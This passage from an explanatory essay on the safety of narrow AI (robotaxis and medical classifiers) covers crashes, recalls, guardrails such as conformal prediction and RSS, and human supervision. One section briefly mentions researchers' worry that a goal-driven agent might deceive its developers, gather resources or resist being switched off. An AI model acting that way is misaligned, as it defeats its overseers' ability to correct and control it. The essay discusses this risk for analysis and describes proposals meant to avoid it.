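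The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it is at 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's faster reaction may have spared the girl a serious injury.

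Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. He writes that Waymo's model covers what a driver does once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should have been more careful before that. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route.

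Waymo's own figures suggest that a slightly lower approach speed would have avoided the collision. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253. If the girl had moved in the same way and the car had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her from 15 mph, because 15² is only 225. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds to every 100 metres.

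Still, 15 mph isn't a safe speed in general. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at that speed would have hit the girl at about 6 mph if she had stepped out one metre closer. Driving more slowly always reduces risk but makes the trip longer. A company that wanted its cars to be able to stop for any child behind any parked vehicle would have to run them at walking pace on many city streets.

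The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating this trade-off. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given how close it was to the school at drop-off time and the young pedestrians nearby. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were in the area. The speed limit alone can't settle this, since the car was traveling 8 mph below it. The car's low speed doesn't prove that its software was being careful either, because it had just turned the corner from a stop sign.

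Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative, defends the Waymo's driving in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He notes that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, which many people don't, and says the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the car.

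Koopman also suggests that Waymo should arguably have kept away from school drop-offs entirely. Narrowing the scope this way would remove the decision about how much to slow down on those streets at those hours. But children also run out near playgrounds and houses, where the car would still have to make that decision.

### Designers' weights and unplanned behaviour

The company that set a car's priorities can answer for a collision, unlike the car itself. As a point about responsibility, then, it is right to object that the car makes none of these decisions because it only carries out what its designers built into it. Riggs told KQED that the cars "are driving based on the rules of the road that we give them".

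Designers can set every priority and still not know what the car will do. Waymo's cars have long had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. According to the company's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with this software that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

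Waymo wanted its cars to stop for school buses and also to keep out of their way. The fault appeared when new predictions made these two rules conflict in a situation where they previously hadn't. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

The case also suggests that ordinary product testing is not enough, because testing before release did not prevent the fault. The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October by monitoring cars on public roads and analysing a rise in the number passing school buses. They began installing a correction on 5 November.

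Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened afterward. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

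A remote worker shared the blame with the planner for at least one later incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a car in Austin, Texas, stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether a school bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

Designers can predict the effects of a change much more easily for a diagnostic classifier than for a driving planner. They can test a new classifier threshold on a set of graded images and count the extra misses and false alarms before any patient is affected. They can test a planner in simulation, but the results depend on which situations they include and on how other people react to the car.

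### Bounded services and non-agentic AI

A better objection is that these systems have no long-term plans and no aims beyond the task. This is true of the products described here, so some fears about advanced AI don't apply to them. Researchers worry that a capable agent with a lasting goal might deceive its developers, gather resources or resist being switched off, because each of these would help with almost any goal. A driving planner selects paths for a car, and a retinal classifier produces a report. Neither has a goal that carries over from one job to the next, or any actions that could serve such a goal.

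Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) bases a general case for AI on this kind of limit. Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. Together, the services could do as wide a range of work as a single general agent, without any one system pursuing long-term goals in the world. Drexler also argued that optimising a system hard for a bounded task tends to restrict its behaviour. Optimising a translation service, for example, doesn't favour plans that fail to improve the translation.

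A robotaxi fits Drexler's limits well, as its task is one trip and its resources are one car. But those limits address what a system might do beyond its task, while the Santa Monica collision and the school-bus citations came from how the cars drove during their trips.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and takes no actions in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions using those theories. Both would represent their own uncertainty, so the system could give a probability when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The proposal removes agency but keeps generality, since such a system could answer questions about almost any subject.

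The eye-screening device is close to this design, although it screens for only one disease. If it also reported the probability of disease, doctors and patients could decide for themselves how to weigh the possible errors. That would return the choice of threshold to the people who bear the consequences, but the clinic would again need someone qualified to assess each patient, and IDx-DR's main attraction is that it removes that need.

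The same approach can't work for driving, because a system that only answered questions about the road would need someone else to steer, and no person can approve ten paths a second. Bengio and colleagues suggest their system could also check agents by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm. A car could use such a checker, but the planner would still have to propose the paths, and someone would have to decide how much estimated risk is too much.

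Narrow scope removes some serious risks. A user can't use a retinal classifier to write malicious software, because it accepts only images and returns only a report. A fault in it can't spread to unrelated work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause systemic effects across several sectors, though they may cause significant problems within their own. A fixed task also gives testers something definite to measure, such as missed disease or injuries per million miles.

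Problems within a sector can still be large. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a weakness in the planner can cause the same mistake in every car that meets a given situation, whereas one human driver who misjudges it blocks one lane. During a mass power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets at once, according to KQED, and the company had to suspend its service.

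## Guardrails that act while the system runs

Developers add guardrails outside the main model because a planner with the wrong weights or estimates can choose a dangerous path. An input check rejects data the model isn't suited to, and the system abstains when its answer is too uncertain. A hard limit blocks an action even if the planner scored it highly. A fallback takes over when the system cannot continue safely.

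### Checking the input

IDx-DR's quality check tests for faults that engineers could list in advance, such as poor focus or a missing part of the retina. To catch unusual inputs that nobody listed, developers use out-of-distribution detection, which applies statistical methods to measure how far a new input lies from the data the model learned from.

One common method works on the numbers inside the network. The developer runs the training images through it and records the values in one of its later layers. These values have a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how widely they spread and which ones vary together. For a new image with values z, the software calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

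D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With only one value, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that produces 17 has a distance of 3.5. The developer picks a limit, say 3, and the software withholds its report for any image whose distance exceeds it.

Suppose a check for strange images flags 90% of them but also 2% of ordinary ones, and one image in 1,000 is strange. Out of 1,000 images, it will flag about 20 ordinary ones and, most of the time, the strange one, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. A clinic can tolerate this because staff can take another photograph or refer the patient. A car that runs the same check ten times a second would get a false alarm every five seconds on average. Its developer can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this also delays its response to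 a real problem.

The model can still be right when the distance is large. For example, a new camera that prints a logo in the corner of every picture might trigger the check even though the retina is perfectly clear. The model also makes mistakes on ordinary images, where the distance is short.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also pass cases to a person when its confidence is low, which is called selective prediction. The two basic measures are coverage, the share of cases the classifier handles itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. For example, a classifier might get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong when it classifies all of them. If it classifies only the 600 with the highest confidence and gets 6 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1%. The method fails if the classifier's confidence is often high when it is wrong.

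Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. It has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each case, the software computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
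3. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new patient, the software reports every answer whose score would be q or less.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the developer takes the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the software reports every answer with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 85% probability of disease gets the single answer "disease". A patient with a 60% probability gets both "disease" and "no disease", so the software in effect abstains and a doctor has to decide.

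The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new patient's data, C(X) is the set of reported answers and Y is the true answer. It requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model need not be any good for this to hold. A bad model just reports "both" more often.

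Clinicians could easily take the guarantee to mean more than it does. It is an average over all patients, so if 10% of them have the disease, a system that was right about every healthy patient and wrong about every sick one would still meet it. Calibrating separately on sick and healthy patients fixes this. An answer of "both" also counts as correct. If 400 of 1,000 patients get that answer, all 100 permitted errors can fall on the other 600, for an error rate of almost 17% among them.

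Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital installs a different X-ray machine and the model now gives the true answer a score above 0.7 in 30% of patients instead of 10%. The sets now contain the truth only 70% of the time, but the software still displays 90%, and nobody can detect the drop without the true diagnoses. Some variants of the method reweight the calibration cases, which requires knowing how the new patients differ. Others adjust q as outcomes arrive, which requires learning those outcomes quickly. The method suits driving even less well, because successive camera frames resemble one another and what they show depends on what the car has just done.

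### A program that reports only normal X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is designed around abstention. It signs off adult chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence, without a radiologist reading them, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist with the possible findings marked. Because the software never issues a final report of disease, the only errors that no one reviews are missed abnormalities. ChestLink received European certification in 2022, and the Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

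Three studies compared ChestLink with human readers on existing X-rays. In a Finnish study of primary care patients, Oxipit reports that the software left 99.8% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist and signed off 36.4% of the normal ones. In a Danish study of hospital patients, it left 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. AuntMinnie reported that it could remove up to 28% of the normal X-rays in that study from the workload. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* covers the third study, which was British. The Finnish and Danish counts in the last two columns are calculated from these percentages.

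| Study | X-rays | Signed off as normal | Abnormal among those signed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9,579 | about 1,700 (18%) | about 10 (0.6%) |
| Denmark | 1,529 | about 130 (9%) | about 10 (8%) |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 426 (4.3%) |

The Danish error rate is much higher than the Finnish one mainly because the software missed a larger share of the abnormal X-rays and because more of the X-rays were abnormal (72% against 52%).

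Most of the errors seem to have been minor. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, said his group found no major mistakes by the software. In the British study, 15 of the 426 disagreements were clinically significant, or about one in every 650 X-rays signed off. That study treated the clinicians' reports as correct. Its published summary counts all 9,821 X-rays among those that clinicians had called normal, which can't be right if clinicians had found something in 426 of them.

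The comparison with radiologists in the Danish study makes the software look better than it is. The software had a higher sensitivity than the original reports, but it also sent at least 72% of the normal X-rays to a radiologist, and a program that sent every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100%.

According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit accounts for differences between hospitals by running ChestLink on a clinic's own X-rays before letting it work autonomously there. This catches a mismatch present at the start, but not one introduced later by a new X-ray machine. For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) used a related method, a prospective silent trial at several centres. In a silent trial, the software analyses new patients' images as they arrive, but its output doesn't affect their care, so researchers can study its failures without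 harming patients.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A car has to keep doing something while it waits for help, so a developer can't rely on abstention alone. The simplex design offers one answer. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An advanced controller, which may be too complicated for anyone to verify, normally runs the machine. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by. A monitor chooses between them in every cycle:

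1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where the machine would be after that action.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside the safe region again.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller early, because once a crash is imminent the simple controller can no longer prevent it. Engineers must therefore verify the simple controller, the monitor and the boundary of the region from which recovery is possible, but they don't need to verify the advanced controller. This greatly reduces the verification work for a driving system, where the advanced controller may be a neural network with millions of parameters.

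### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules, can supply such a boundary. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted rules that a car could provably follow, because demonstrating their target fatality rate through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software could mean repeating the test.

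The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the lead car | to be found |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
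| v_f | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | Hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Least braking the rear car will apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | Hardest braking expected of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case these values allow. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car speeds up for half a second, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs another 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. It travels 68.2 metres in all, so the gap must be at least 68.2 − 25, or about 43 metres.

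When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what the paper calls a proper response. During the response time, it can do anything except accelerate at more than 3 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In a simplex design, d_min would be the boundary and the simple controller would do this braking. The planner could weigh comfort and lost time freely at a gap of 50 metres, but at 40 metres the simple controller would take over.

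The proof that the rear car never hits the lead car works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS rules, including the one for two cars driving towards each other. In that case the two cars' stopping distances add up, so the safe gap would be about 136 metres with the same values.

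### What the rule takes for granted

The proof holds only if the lead car never brakes harder than the rule assumes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap grows from 43 metres to 48, and in the worst case a rear car that kept only 43 will hit it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming harder braking makes the rule safer but forces cars further apart. If the rule assumed that the lead car could stop instantly, the gap would be 68 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off and argued that regulation should set the values the rule assumes.

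IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the behaviour of other road users that a safety model has to make assumptions about in common traffic situations, such as how fast they may go, how hard they may brake or turn and how long they may take to respond. Developers must set reasonable and foreseeable limits on this behaviour, but the standard doesn't prescribe the values. One company could assume that lead cars brake at no more than 6 m/s², and another could assume 8 m/s². In the example above, the first company's cars could follow at 35 metres, while the second's would have to stay 43 metres back.

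The rule also depends on perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their rules on the assumption that hardware and software work without error. They deal with sensing mistakes separately, mainly through independent sensors that can each detect the same object. If the measured gap is 5 metres too long, the worst-case effect is the same as if the lead car had braked at 10 m/s². If the sensors don't detect the lead car at all, the software cannot calculate the gap.

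Even a perfect version of the rules wouldn't prevent every collision. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others, but a car with traffic on every side can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

### Stopping and pulling over

A driving system that detects a fault has several fallbacks, and the right one depends on what still works. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used five levels of fallback, according to an investigation report it published (Cruise, 2024).

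| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair |
| 3 | Driving ability is at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Slows to a stop on the backup system, away from junctions |
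| 5 | The main driving system has failed completely | Stops quickly in its lane |

Engineers call the end point of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term overstates how safe the car is, because it only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the car may be in a fast lane. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires more driving, which made a serious injury worse in October 2023.

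### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise commissioned the investigation report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

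| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
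| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Between the two stops the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed still. But just before contact, most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on, and they detected only a raised leg to one side. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it selected a pullover into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop. If either the impact had been classified correctly or the map had been right, the car should have stayed where it was.

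Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed. The car carried out the fallback its designers had planned, but it had misjudged the collision. Some safeguards partly worked. The car had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian before it hit her, but it still braked because it detected something in the road. The check on wheel speeds then ended the manoeuvre, even though the car had no sign that a person was trapped. Without that check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

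Exponent and Koopman differ on the first impact. Exponent says in its summary that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman cites a calculation deeper in Exponent's analysis, which indicates that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact completely. At 18.4 mph, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 4.8 of the available 6.6 metres to stop, which left only about 0.2 seconds to react. Koopman's stronger point is that the risk was visible earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car predicted that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but the software didn't account for a possible collision between them.

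Koopman also argues that the car should have waited for remote staff after the collision. They connected while it was already pulling over. He suspects that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets had encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. A short wait would have held up traffic, but that matters little compared with the danger of moving a car when nobody knows where an injured person is.

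In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so driving on public roads might well not have revealed the problem in advance. Cruise said the car would have stayed still with the new software. The company had already paused its driverless fleet, two days after California suspended its permit over both the crash and what Cruise had told regulators.

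### The San Francisco power cut

Staying still would have been the right response for the Cruise car with a person under it, but stopping caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage affected nearly a third of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there.

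Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Few cars normally need confirmation at the same time. During the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up and cars waited in the street for answers. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages.

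Such a system can become overloaded quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and 20 people each answer one request a minute. The staff can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive 200. If traffic signals go dark and every car asks four times an hour, 4,000 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 2,800 an hour. A developer who judged the fallback by the behaviour of a single car would see a brief, sensible pause and miss the overload.

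Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

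Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. The cars are designed to stop when their software's confidence is low, so the company has to prevent that from happening across the whole fleet at once, or be able to clear the cars when it does.

That evening Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it then announced a software update to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", better emergency procedures, and new training for first responders. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and agreed that it relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

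The update should reduce the number of requests by letting more cars cross without confirmation, but a car that misjudges whose turn it is may now cause a collision instead of a delay. The update would matter most in a disaster that also cut the cars' connection to remote staff, because a disconnected car can't get an answer however many people are on duty. Axios reported that the December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

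## Human supervision as a safeguard

A human supervisor reduces risk only with enough time to act, enough information to see that the system is wrong, the skill to do better, attention at the right moment, and the authority to overrule the system. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's remote staff knew how to help each waiting car but did not have enough time.

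Supervisors also add errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of patients. A doctor who checks its reports corrects 70% of the wrong ones but also wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. The combined error rate is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.6%, which is slightly better than the classifier alone. If the maker then cuts the classifier's error rate to 0.5%, the same doctor raises it to about 1.1%. The doctor may still be worth having if the errors they catch are missed cancers and the ones they add are unnecessary appointments.

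Attention is often the weakest of the five conditions because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led them to reject it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

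### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

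| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
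| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The software had failed to predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. An alert at that point would have come too late anyway. The car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, which left roughly a tenth of a second to react. Uber's plan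 therefore depended on the operator noticing the woman without help from the system.

According to the NTSB, the view was clear, the streetlights were adequate, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. The operator also had the skill and authority to intervene. Her three weeks of training covered jaywalking pedestrians, she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she could disengage it by touching the brake or the wheel.

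She was not paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The problem went beyond one employee's misconduct. The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring by a person who has come to trust a machine. Uber banned phone use, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, even though its managers rarely looked at the videos. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so a driving system becomes harder to supervise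 as it improves.

Uber had made the driver's job even harder. About five months before the crash, it removed the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events, and gave that task to the driver. It also designed its system to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

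When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking active and stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking, so that preventing a crash no longer depended solely on the operator's attention.

### Driver assistance in private cars

Uber could train its operators, pair them up and film them, but someone who buys a car with a Level 2 system may get no training, even though they must still watch the road. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation caused crashes of two Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

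NHTSA found the same pattern in a much larger set of crashes. In an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024, it sorted 467 crashes by type. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because cars with the new software had also crashed. The counts don't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less likely, since they leave out distance driven and the times a driver stepped in.

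Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets but is still Level 2. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Drivers are less able to correct the system in these conditions, because whatever obscures the cameras' view may also obscure theirs.

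In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or entered the opposing lane. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. A driver may have several seconds to notice a stopped truck ahead, but less than a second if the car suddenly turns towards oncoming traffic. Opening an investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect, but if the reports are accurate, a camera that checks where drivers are looking won't fix the problem.

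### What remote staff can and cannot do

People also supervise driverless cars remotely. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, which Waymo uses, the car's software controls the driving while a person responds to queries from the software or suggests a path around an obstacle.

Remote staff can't prevent an imminent collision. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the office, a person needs 2 seconds to understand the scene and respond, and the response takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the car. A car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres in those 2.4 seconds, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Remote staff are useful mainly when the car can wait, for example when it has stopped at a blocked lane.

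Unlike the operator in Tempe, they do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, because the car calls them when it needs help. But they are called only about problems the car recognises. In Phoenix, Waymos drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, so nothing prompted a call for help.

Even when a car does ask for help, the answer can be wrong, as it was when a remote worker in Austin told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Makers therefore have to decide how much authority a remote answer should have. If the car always obeys, one mistaken click can send it past a school bus, but if it can reject the answer, the worker can't correct the car's mistakes. A maker could let workers order a car to stay put at any time but send it forward only if its own sensors detect no conflict. More cars would then get stuck, and someone would have to go out and move them.

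### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A radiologist usually has far more time than a driver, but automation bias can still lead to mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the researchers supplied a grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

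| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the image and choose any grade. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

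The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have misread them anyway. The readers also knew that their answers would not affect a patient. On the other hand, the supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so the readers had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good product.

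### Loss of skill

Supervision also depends on a skill that may fade when a machine does much of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on live video. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

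Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

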